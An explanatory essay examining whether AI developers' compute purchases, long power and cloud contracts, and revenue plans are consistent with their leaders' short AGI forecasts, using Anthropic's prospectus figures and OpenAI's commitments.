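# Why long-horizon corporate investment may be rational even under short AGI timelines

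## How spending is used to test what AI companies believe about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The leaders of the companies that train the most capable AI models have said since at least early 2025 that AGI is a few years away, and by late 2026 several of them put it within about three years. Yet their companies sign contracts for computing capacity that run as far as 2045, sell advertising, and buy fewer chips and data centres than such a forecast seems to call for. Critics conclude that the leaders do not believe their own forecasts, while defenders answer that the spending makes sense even for someone who expects AGI that soon.

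The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put this charge to Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had just given roughly even odds that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic had then been stressing how responsibly it bought compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models), since human wages total about $50 trillion a year and a company about to own a substitute for the best workers should want the biggest data centre it can get. He supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, which at $10 billion per gigawatt makes $100 billion a year. Amodei said the numbers were too small but declined to give the real ones, and defended his caution by saying that a forecast wrong by one year could bankrupt the company.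 Patel said this still sounded like the outlook of somebody who thinks trillions of dollars in value are ten years off, and Amodei replied that this was not his view.

### What the leaders forecast

Amodei's "country of geniuses" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, use any interface open to a person doing digital work, and act on the physical world through those interfaces. This is a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense, since most intellectual work does not require a Nobel laureate's ability. He called his one-to-three-year timeline a hunch. He put the probability of arrival within ten years at 90% at one point in the interview and at 95% to 99% at another. Taken literally, these statements place about half the probability after February 2029, with most of that half before 2036. A critic who compares Anthropic's budget with a belief in "AGI by 2029" is therefore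 testing a firmer belief than Amodei expressed.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. This forecast, which has no probability attached, points to late 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes a severe test, which is to train the system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

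Demis Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as handling the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as covering the whole of human cognition, including new scientific theories. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. The two founders agree less closely than they seem to, because if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's figures would put full AGI, which is roughly what Hassabis is talking about, between 2031 and 2034.

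It is harder to tell what Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believes about timing, because his public statements conflict. In July 2026 he said that the singularity, the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He came closest to giving a date in August, in interviews for the TIME profile *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), when he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (Latent Space, 2026). In September he announced that OpenAI had its "AI research intern", a milestone the company had set itself for that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). But on a podcast released on December 6, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", without giving a date or a probability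 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Different definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

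An older complaint is that AGI forecasts are conveniently timed. In early 2025, when Hassabis was saying "a handful of years" and Amodei two or three, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* observed that such dates are near enough to tantalise but far enough off that people will have forgotten them when they come due. The forecasts have held up better since then than that suggests. Amodei's two to three years from January 2025 have not run out, and Hassabis's range has shortened roughly as fast as time has passed, as it should if his predicted date has not moved. Still, people risk little by making a forecast, while a data centre costs billions, so it is natural to look at spending on data centres for evidence of what companies believe.

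### From a purchase to a belief

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the theory behind this kind of inference in 1938, as it applies to shoppers. Economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction they bring, which nobody can observe. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B. If the shopper later buys B at prices where A would have cost no more, the two choices conflict, and no single ranking of the baskets explains both. Economists call this approach revealed preference. It works because preferences are the only unknown. The observer can see the prices and the budget, and the shopper knows what is in each basket.

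With a data centre, what the buyer gets depends on the future. The purchase reflects beliefs, goals and constraints all at once, and an outsider can work back to the belief only by already knowing the other two. A toy model shows how much hangs on them. Let a block of compute cost C, and let it bring in V if AGI arrives within three years and nothing if it does not. Let p be the buyer's probability that AGI arrives in time. A buyer who cares only about expected profit will buy when

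p × V > C

Suppose C is $100 billion and V is $400 billion. Buying then shows that p is above 25%, and refusing shows that p is 25% or lower. But suppose several rivals will also have AGI and will compete prices down, so that V is only $150 billion. A company that sees a 50% chance of AGI within three years would then refuse, because half of $150 billion is less than the cost. And if no lender will advance the $100 billion, a refusal shows nothing about p. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person's probabilities and goals can in principle be inferred together from choices among bets, but his method needs a complete and consistent pattern of choices. A company makes only a few purchases, each under different conditions.

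In early 2025, soon after Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, the company expanded into consumer applications and media. An observer could easily have read the expansion as a loss of faith in AGI. Altman gave a different explanation in a July 2026 podcast, which 龙 summarised in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He said OpenAI was buying compute on a large scale and worried that revenue would not keep up, so it wanted other businesses that could use the chips if that happened. Altman is an interested party and was speaking a year and a half later, so his account is weak evidence of what he believed in 2025. But it shows how someone could consistently expect AGI soon and still build consumer products, out of doubt about revenue.

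Sarma and colleagues put the point generally: two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may act differently, because they differ in values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. The same study nonetheless lists capital investment among the inputs that carry real predictive signal, since investors have their own money at stake. Both can be true if the signal is a matter of degree, and there is a standard way to measure the degree:

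posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the company believes in a short timeline divided by the probability that it does not, both judged before seeing the action. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the action if the company believes in a short timeline, divided by its probability if the company does not. If a company would sell subscriptions to a popular product with probability 0.9 either way, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Selling them is then no evidence about what the company believes, even if it seems inconsistent with the leader's speeches. If an action instead has probability 0.3 when the company believes and 0.6 when it does not, the ratio is one half, so the odds halve. Someone who began at even odds ends at one to two, a fall from 50% to 33%. Someone who began at four to one ends at two to one, and still thinks it 67% likely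 that the company believes in a short timeline.

These numbers are invented, and most arguments of this kind in effect rely on invented numbers too, usually unstated ones. Critics tend to estimate only the numerator, the probability that a believer would sign a given contract. They find it low and stop there, though a company with no view about AGI might be just as unlikely to sign. Ratios for several suspicious actions can be multiplied only if the actions are independent of one another, given whether the company holds the belief. Three such actions, each with a ratio of one half, would cut the odds of belief to an eighth of their starting value. But advertising, subscriptions and modest compute orders may all result from a single shortage of cash, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

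Amodei or Altman may hold a view about AGI that the board, the finance department and the lenders do not share, and a long contract needs agreement from all of them. Spending is therefore better evidence of what this group could agree on than of what the chief executive privately believes.

### Too long and too little

Critics make two opposite accusations. One is that the companies commit for too long. If AGI will remake the economy by 2029, it is strange to promise payments into the 2040s for a kind of data centre designed in 2026. The other, which Patel made, is that they buy too little.

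A company that signs a single long contract for compute can be accused both of spending too little now and of committing to spend too much later. Suppose it can spend $100 billion as either $5 billion a year for twenty years or $50 billion a year for two. If it were sure that AGI would arrive in two years, and that compute would be what mattered then, it would seem to want the short contract, which gives ten times the capacity in those two years and leaves nothing to pay afterwards. Answering one accusation can also make the other worse. Fear of bankruptcy is a fair reason to order less, but it makes twenty years of fixed payments harder to understand.

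Amodei partly answered Patel with figures for the whole industry. He roughly estimated that AI companies together were building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, about the scale Patel thought someone who expects AGI soon should want. But the industry's total can't be used to test what any one company believes, because it includes spending by companies whose leaders expect AGI later or do not forecast it.

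Some companies spend heavily on AI even though their leaders are sceptical of AGI claims. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in a podcast interview in February 2025 that for a company to proclaim an AGI milestone was "benchmark hacking", and that the better test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. A month earlier, Microsoft had put its spending on AI data centres for that fiscal year at about $80 billion. Amodei, who has one of the shortest timelines in the industry, told Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors. If spending simply followed belief, one would expect Anthropic to spend more than Microsoft. Critics who infer from Anthropic's restraint that Amodei secretly expects AGI late should also infer from Microsoft's spending that Nadella secretly expects it soon, but few do.

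Defenders of the companies have five main replies: revenue pays for compute, AGI may be slow to earn money, its date is uncertain, rivals force the spending, and capital may keep its value after AGI arrives. Each is easy to make sound plausible, so the standard has to be fairly strict. A reply succeeds if it shows that the spending was the best choice for someone with the stated belief, given the alternatives they really had. Showing only that the spending wasn't absurd for a believer is too weak, because that is true of nearly everything companies do.

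Anyone defending AI leaders against the charge that their spending contradicts their short AGI timelines should also specify which purchases a believer would not make. If every purchase is equally likely whether or not a leader believes in short timelines, then neither critics nor leaders can cite spending as evidence of what the leaders believe. The bankruptcy-risk explanation is better because it rules out some purchases. A leader who buys less compute for fear that AGI will come a year late should also refuse large fixed payments that the company could not meet in that case.

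## What the long contracts contain and how soon they pay back

Whether a company could meet its fixed payments if AGI came late depends on their size, when they fall due and whether the company can get out of them. Anthropic has disclosed the most, because US law required it to publish a prospectus (Form S-1) before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so its figures come from suppliers, company announcements and presentations that reached the press.

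In the 10 November 2026 version of its prospectus, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion, including that first year, by the end of 2030. Nearly all the remaining $449.3 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

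About half the money is therefore due after 2030, well past February 2029, the date by which Amodei gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses." But that half is spread over many more years, so it averages about $30 billion a year, compared with about $106 billion for the first half. This schedule is less odd for someone with a short timeline than the phrase "commitments to 2045" suggests. It isn't evidence for a short timeline, though, since any growing company has signed more contracts for next year's capacity than for 2040's.

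Part of the total may never come due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes its figures from the 2 November version, which put the total at $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion was in arrangements that had termination rights or depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or getting permits. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this portion by September 2027. Excluding all $213.8 billion leaves commitments of about $680 billion.

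Other totals have circulated, and they differ mainly because they count different things. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, covers spending with six partners over a decade. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) arrives at $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic. It leaves out data-centre leases, because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing and the same money could then count twice. The $900.9 billion does include leases, among them an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by 30 September. (The near match with the $451.6 billion due by 2030 is a coincidence.)

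### Chips, cloud capacity and power

Anthropic owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its commitments under leases that had not yet started grew from about $50 billion to $321.4 billion, according to an analysis of its prospectus (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the chips, buildings and power plants, and they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

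The chip leases are much shorter than the power contracts. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases chips for five years and houses them in dedicated data centres run by partners, committing to the buildings before the chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent on these leases at $125.2 billion before interest. A five-year lease that begins in 2028 ends in 2033, so most of what Anthropic owes around 2040 must be under other contracts.

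Anthropic's purchase commitments, chiefly to cloud providers, run from one to twenty years. The three largest cloud deals set minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, a total of $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These contracts are take-or-pay: Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. But it pays only as the supplier delivers, so if a data centre opens two years late, the payments for it also start two years late.

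The longest terms are for power and for some of the sites. Some arrangements have initial terms of twenty years, with a price that rises annually, take-or-pay payments, and uncapped fuel costs passed on to Anthropic. Some of the planned sites will burn natural gas in their own generators because the grid can't supply them soon enough. Anthropic carries the risk of higher gas prices and pipeline bottlenecks at those sites, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's power contract, and it pledged in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres.

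The lengths of these contracts roughly match the working lives of the equipment. An AI chip is competitive for perhaps five years, while a gas turbine or a substation lasts for decades. A twenty-year power contract therefore reflects how long turbines last more than any forecast about AI.

### Why suppliers and lenders ask for twenty years

A developer who builds a power plant for a data centre borrows most of the cost. The plant can't be moved and may have only one customer. If that customer leaves after three years, the developer still owes most of the debt, so the lender wants a buyer who has promised to pay for most of the plant's life. The lender also wants the buyer to cover fuel costs without a cap, because if the electricity price were fixed, a jump in the price of gas could bankrupt the developer and leave the lender unpaid.

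A shorter contract also raises the buyer's annual payments. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion and its owner needs an 8% return. Ignoring running costs, the owner can recover the investment and earn that return with payments of about $1.0 billion a year for twenty years, $2.5 billion a year for five, or $3.9 billion a year for three. The three-year price is an upper limit, because an owner who expected to find another buyer afterwards would ask for less.

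A company that expects AGI in three years, and is short of cash until then, gets almost four times as much power for each dollar it pays in those years if it signs a twenty-year contract instead of a short one. It also takes on a long debt, but that hardly matters if it expects AGI to make it rich. The contract looks foolish only to a company that expects the site to lose its value and expects to have to keep paying anyway. So a twenty-year term is weak evidence about whether a company expects AGI soon, with a likelihood ratio probably not far from one.

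Lenders accept shorter terms when a stronger company backs the tenant. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of one batch of Anthropic's chips and the buildings that will hold them. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI processors and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip designer that profits from sales of these processors, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and last in line for repayment, and it pays 8.5%. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, the lease runs for ten years with two options to extend by five, Google backs the rent, and the debt pays 7.75%.

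Lake Mariner suggests that lenders do not always insist on twenty-year contracts. A buyer who strongly suspected that a site would be worthless by 2035 should want a ten-year contract with options to extend, and should be willing to pay extra for those options. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have got such terms for new gas plants, because electricity demand is growing faster than supply and a power developer with several eager customers has little reason to offer options.

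Anthropic can also put off part of its chip rent. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes with 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $1 billion of rent put off for five years grows to $1.54 billion. A company that expected to be far richer in five years would like these terms, but so would a company that lacked the cash.

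### What OpenAI has signed and what it has planned

The best-known total for OpenAI's commitments is also the loosest. In November 2025 Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). In July it reportedly raised the projection to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), a figure that 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, also relay from a September New York Times report. But a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", while February's figure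 covered "compute", so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

| Total | Date | Period | What it counts | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Eight years | AI infrastructure | Contracts mixed with looser agreements |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Compute | Plan |
| About $750 billion | July and September 2026 | To 2030 | Compute | Forecast |
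| $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure | Projection for a deal |
| $730.4 billion | November 2026 | Varies by contract | Signed contracts, including "up to" amounts | Signed, exit terms mostly unpublished |

Much of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from the shorter period. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years to 2030 is $120 billion a year. The $856 billion works out at $171 billion a year, close to the original rate. Anyone who reads the February figure as a loss of confidence in AGI would also have to conclude that OpenAI had regained that confidence by July.

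The signed contracts are better evidence than projections, which OpenAI can change on its own. Three contracts make up most of the total: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. The Amazon contract lasts eight years, while Microsoft's has no published timetable. AIStockWire found no public statement of whether OpenAI can cancel these commitments, which total $688 billion. Without one, there is no basis for assuming either that the contracts are binding for their full value or that OpenAI is free to leave.

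Looser agreements can shrink a great deal. The chip maker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). This was an investment in OpenAI, not an order for compute by OpenAI, but a letter of intent to buy compute would be no more binding.

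### A twenty-year contract can pay back in four years

A contract's length determines when the last payment is due. Payback time is how long an investment takes to earn back its whole cost, including payments still owed, and it can be much shorter than the contract.

Take a power contract at $1 billion a year for twenty years. A dollar due in year t is worth 1/1.08^t today if the buyer discounts at 8%, which is close to what the lenders in Anthropic's projects charge. Added up, the twenty payments have a present value of

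$1 billion × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) / 0.08 = $9.8 billion

Suppose the site earns $3 billion a year after all costs except power. Discounted in the same way, four years of earnings are worth $9.9 billion. That is slightly more than the cost of all twenty years of power, so the owner could shut the site down after four years and still come out ahead.

The answer depends heavily on the $3 billion, as the table shows.

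| Yearly earnings before paying for power | Years until they cover the whole contract |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 3.9 |
| $2 billion | 6.5 |
| $1.5 billion | 9.6 |
| $1 billion | 20 |
| $0.9 billion | Never |
| $3 billion at first, falling 20% a year | 8.3 |
| $3 billion at first, falling 25% a year | Never |

The last two rows are probably the most relevant, because earnings from a given site are more likely to fall than to stay level as chips age and competitors cut prices. A fall of 20% a year roughly doubles the payback time, and at 25% the contract never pays back, even though the site earns three times its power bill in the first year. Anthropic's customer contracts don't protect it against such a fall. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of the company's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with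 little or no notice.

The illustration also understates costs because it uses level payments, while Anthropic's contracts have rising prices and uncapped fuel costs. If the payment rose by 2.5% a year, the present value would be $11.8 billion and payback would take 4.9 years. If higher gas prices raised the bill by half for the whole term, payback would take 6.5 years.

In the example, a fifth year of chip rent is still due when the four years end. Investors put up $34.5 billion for somewhat more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's chips, and repaying that over five years would take about $8 billion a year. Counting a five-year lease of that size among the payments still owed lengthens payback from 3.9 years to 4.7. The longest contract is not necessarily the largest, since the chips cost about $32 billion in present value, more than three times as much as twenty years of power.

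A rough check against the prospectus suggests that the assumed $3 billion is about right for such a site, if one accepts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and compute costs of $9.9 billion, or $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, a site with $8 billion of chip rent and $1 billion of power would bring in about $15.5 billion a year. Anthropic's reported adjusted operating margin of 15% would leave $2.3 billion after the costs that the measure includes, or $3.3 billion before power.

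Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. On that basis, the same site would earn only about $0.5 billion a year before power costs, and the contract would never pay back. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If those are temporary, the adjusted figure is the better guide. But both figures come from a single quarter of a fast-growing company, which is a poor basis for a twenty-year estimate.

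A site with a four-year payback may still not pay back before AGI, because the four years begin when the site opens. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an agreement for up to about 8 gigawatts at a complex in Ohio, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due by 2028. If that first part opened in 2028 and earned as much as the site in the example, it would pay back in 2032. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Altman expected OpenAI to declare it sooner than that. On either timeline, most of the return on a site like this would have to come after AGI, and the payback calculation doesn't show whether it will.

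### Resale, subletting and renegotiation

A long contract is less of a burden if the buyer can leave it. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable ones include the minimum amounts owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though Anthropic can end these commitments if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also drop certain parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them.

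Most of the conditions attached to the $213.8 billion work similarly. If the cloud company Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, another supplier, must use its best efforts to obtain financing. Such terms release Anthropic if a supplier fails, but not if Anthropic changes its mind about AGI. They might still help in a slump, since lenders would probably stop funding the weaker suppliers at about the time Anthropic wanted less capacity.

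Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which owns large data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi, have the clearest exit terms. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Under the terms in the prospectus, notice is possible only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic can stop paying within about three months, but SpaceX can stop supplying computing just as fast, which would be a problem for a company that believed 2028 was the decisive year.

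Anthropic could also sublet capacity it didn't need. SpaceX did something similar when it hurried to build sites for its own AI unit and then rented capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Companies can also transfer equipment to each other. Anthropic reportedly took over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, which Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls the largest of its kind.

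Both deals took place during a shortage. Suppose Anthropic stopped needing the site in the example after three years. Seventeen payments of $1 billion would remain, with a present value of $9.1 billion, compared with $9.8 billion at the start. If a new tenant covered 70% of each payment, Anthropic would lose $2.7 billion. If AGI were late and every AI developer were giving up capacity at once, a new tenant might cover only 30%, and the loss would be $6.4 billion. If AGI had arrived and everyone wanted more compute, subletting would be easy, but Anthropic would probably want to keep the site.

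The remaining option is renegotiation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have reason to accept smaller or later payments because they all own stakes in Anthropic. If they forced it into bankruptcy, they would lose part of their investment as well as a customer. The lenders to a single data centre own no such stake and can call on guarantors first. If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips that Broadcom guarantees, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and Anthropic would lose the compute.

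## Revenue as the means of paying for compute

In his interview with Patel, Amodei explained why a developer would use some of its chips to serve customers even if AGI were two years away. If it put all its compute into training, it would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign deals to buy more compute for the following year. It also has to keep training new models, because otherwise it would fall behind and lose its customers.

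In this argument, a developer sells access to its current model and uses the revenue to persuade lenders and shareholders that it will be able to pay much larger bills later. It uses their money to reserve data centres, which take a year or two to build. It then trains a better model there, sells access to that, and repeats the cycle.

The developer can't pay for compute from its own revenue alone, because each model costs so much more than the last. In Amodei's example, which uses made-up round numbers, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. That leaves $3 billion a year, enough to recover the training cost in four months. But the developer spends $10 billion training the successor in the same year, so it ends the year $7 billion short and has to get that money from outsiders.

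Amodei's claim is too strong if it means that nobody will fund an AI developer without customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. But that sum is less than a tenth of what lenders committed to one batch of Anthropic's chips, so the claim may well hold for a developer that wants to train the largest models.

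Revenue takes time to turn into compute, which limits what this loop can explain. If a new data centre takes a year or two to build, revenue helps a developer reach AGI only if the developer earns it at least that long beforehand. Amodei gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" by February 2029. On that timeline, the developer would need the revenue by some point between early 2027 and early 2028. A developer can get existing capacity sooner, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but only if someone has chips to spare.

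### Amodei's model of a profitable year

A developer has to order compute before it knows what demand will be. In Amodei's simplified model, a developer pays $100 billion for a year of compute and plans to use half to serve customers and half for training. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. More generally, a developer that forecasts demand correctly makes a profit if the share of its compute used for training is smaller than its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Here training uses 50% of the compute and the gross margin is 67%.

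If the forecast is wrong, customers in effect decide how much compute is left for research. Each dollar of compute that serves them brings in three dollars, which gives these results if the developer serves everyone willing to pay:

| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |
| $150 billion (forecast) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
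| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | None |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | Loss of $40 billion |

High demand raises a developer's revenue but leaves fewer chips for research, while low demand loses the company money but gives researchers more chips than planned. A developer that expects this year's training run to produce AGI should therefore hope for low demand. Only a developer that expects to need at least one more round of data centres has a reason to prefer the revenue.

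The model leaves out every cost except compute. In Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, other costs were roughly 27% of revenue, even on the company's adjusted figures. The same share of $150 billion would be $40 billion, which would cut the profit to $10 billion. If those costs stayed fixed, a 7% revenue shortfall would eliminate that profit. OpenAI had a larger shortfall in November, when its revenue was nearly 20% below target, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.

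### Whether a believer would keep the profit

Anthropic had told investors that it expected to be profitable from 2028. Patel objected that Amodei thought the "country of geniuses" might exist around then, so the company should want to put its money into building more of those geniuses. He argued that a company that makes a profit is in effect saying that other companies can do more with the money.

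Part of Amodei's answer was that profit comes from forecasting errors. A developer orders its compute long in advance, so if it underestimates demand, it ends up with money it can't spend on that year's compute. This explains an unexpected profit, but not the $50 billion in his own model, which the developer makes when its forecast is exactly right.

Amodei also said that the returns to training compute are logarithmic. Each doubling improves a model by about the same amount, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Raising the share of compute used for training from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by only 1.4, and he thought the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring better engineers.

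If a developer's compute triples every year, as Amodei estimated for the industry, it would have 1.4 times the training compute in roughly 3.7 months anyway (log 1.4 / log 3 = 0.31 years). To get that increase now, the developer has to turn away customers who would have paid $60 billion. Amodei also expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Suppose Anthropic earned a third of $2 trillion a year and kept a third of that as profit, as in his model. Reaching that profit 3.7 months sooner would be worth about $68 billion. Someone certain of AGI might narrowly accept that trade, but someone who gave AGI even odds would refuse.

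Patel's proposal does better because it spends the profit, which doesn't require turning customers away. Another $50 billion of compute would double the amount available for training, giving a lead of 7.6 months, worth about $140 billion. At even odds, the expected value is $70 billion, more than the compute would cost. But if better algorithms speed up progress as much as extra chips do, the lead halves and the expected value falls to only $35 billion. A developer that had committed its whole expected profit in advance would also lose money if revenue fell short at all.

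Logarithmic returns are a weaker defence once AGI exists, because they apply to training a model, not to running it. A second data centre could then run a second country of geniuses. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real one.

The need for revenue explains why a believer in short timelines would have customers, but not why they would plan for a large profit. Amodei has to appeal to the risk of bankruptcy to explain that.

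### Who pays for compute in 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan, more than five times that revenue. Lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

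The lenders were willing to do so largely because stronger companies backed the payments, as Broadcom did for the chips. The lenders also pay for the chips in about sixteen stages as the chips arrive, so the loan stays roughly in line with the value of the chips they could seize. For the buildings, separate companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion in total. They lease the finished space to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which supplies it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. Broadcom and Google gain when more chips are in use, so they have a reason to use their good credit to support a customer, and they put up no cash unless something goes wrong.

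Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

This conclusion partly weakens and partly supports the claim that AI developers need revenue to buy compute. A developer that can borrow five times its revenue has less need to pursue every extra billion in sales. But Anthropic's revenue had risen about tenfold in each of the previous two years, and the lenders were counting on more growth. It is hard to imagine them lending on these terms to a company with nothing to sell. Revenue mattered here mainly as evidence that the company could pay later, and much less as cash.

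Shareholders have provided even more money. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion before fees from its initial public offering in November 2026, and it sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the public offering was the largest IPO in history. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, which suggests that Anthropic could have raised more.

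Some of this money comes from companies that Anthropic pays. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined its funding round in May, according to an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. A supplier can profit from such an investment even if the shares do badly, as long as Anthropic buys enough of the supplier's chips. A supplier's investment is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic's revenue has persuaded investors than a pension fund's investment would be.

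Before the sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue. But Mowshowitz explains the loss as an accounting effect, because the rise in Anthropic's value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

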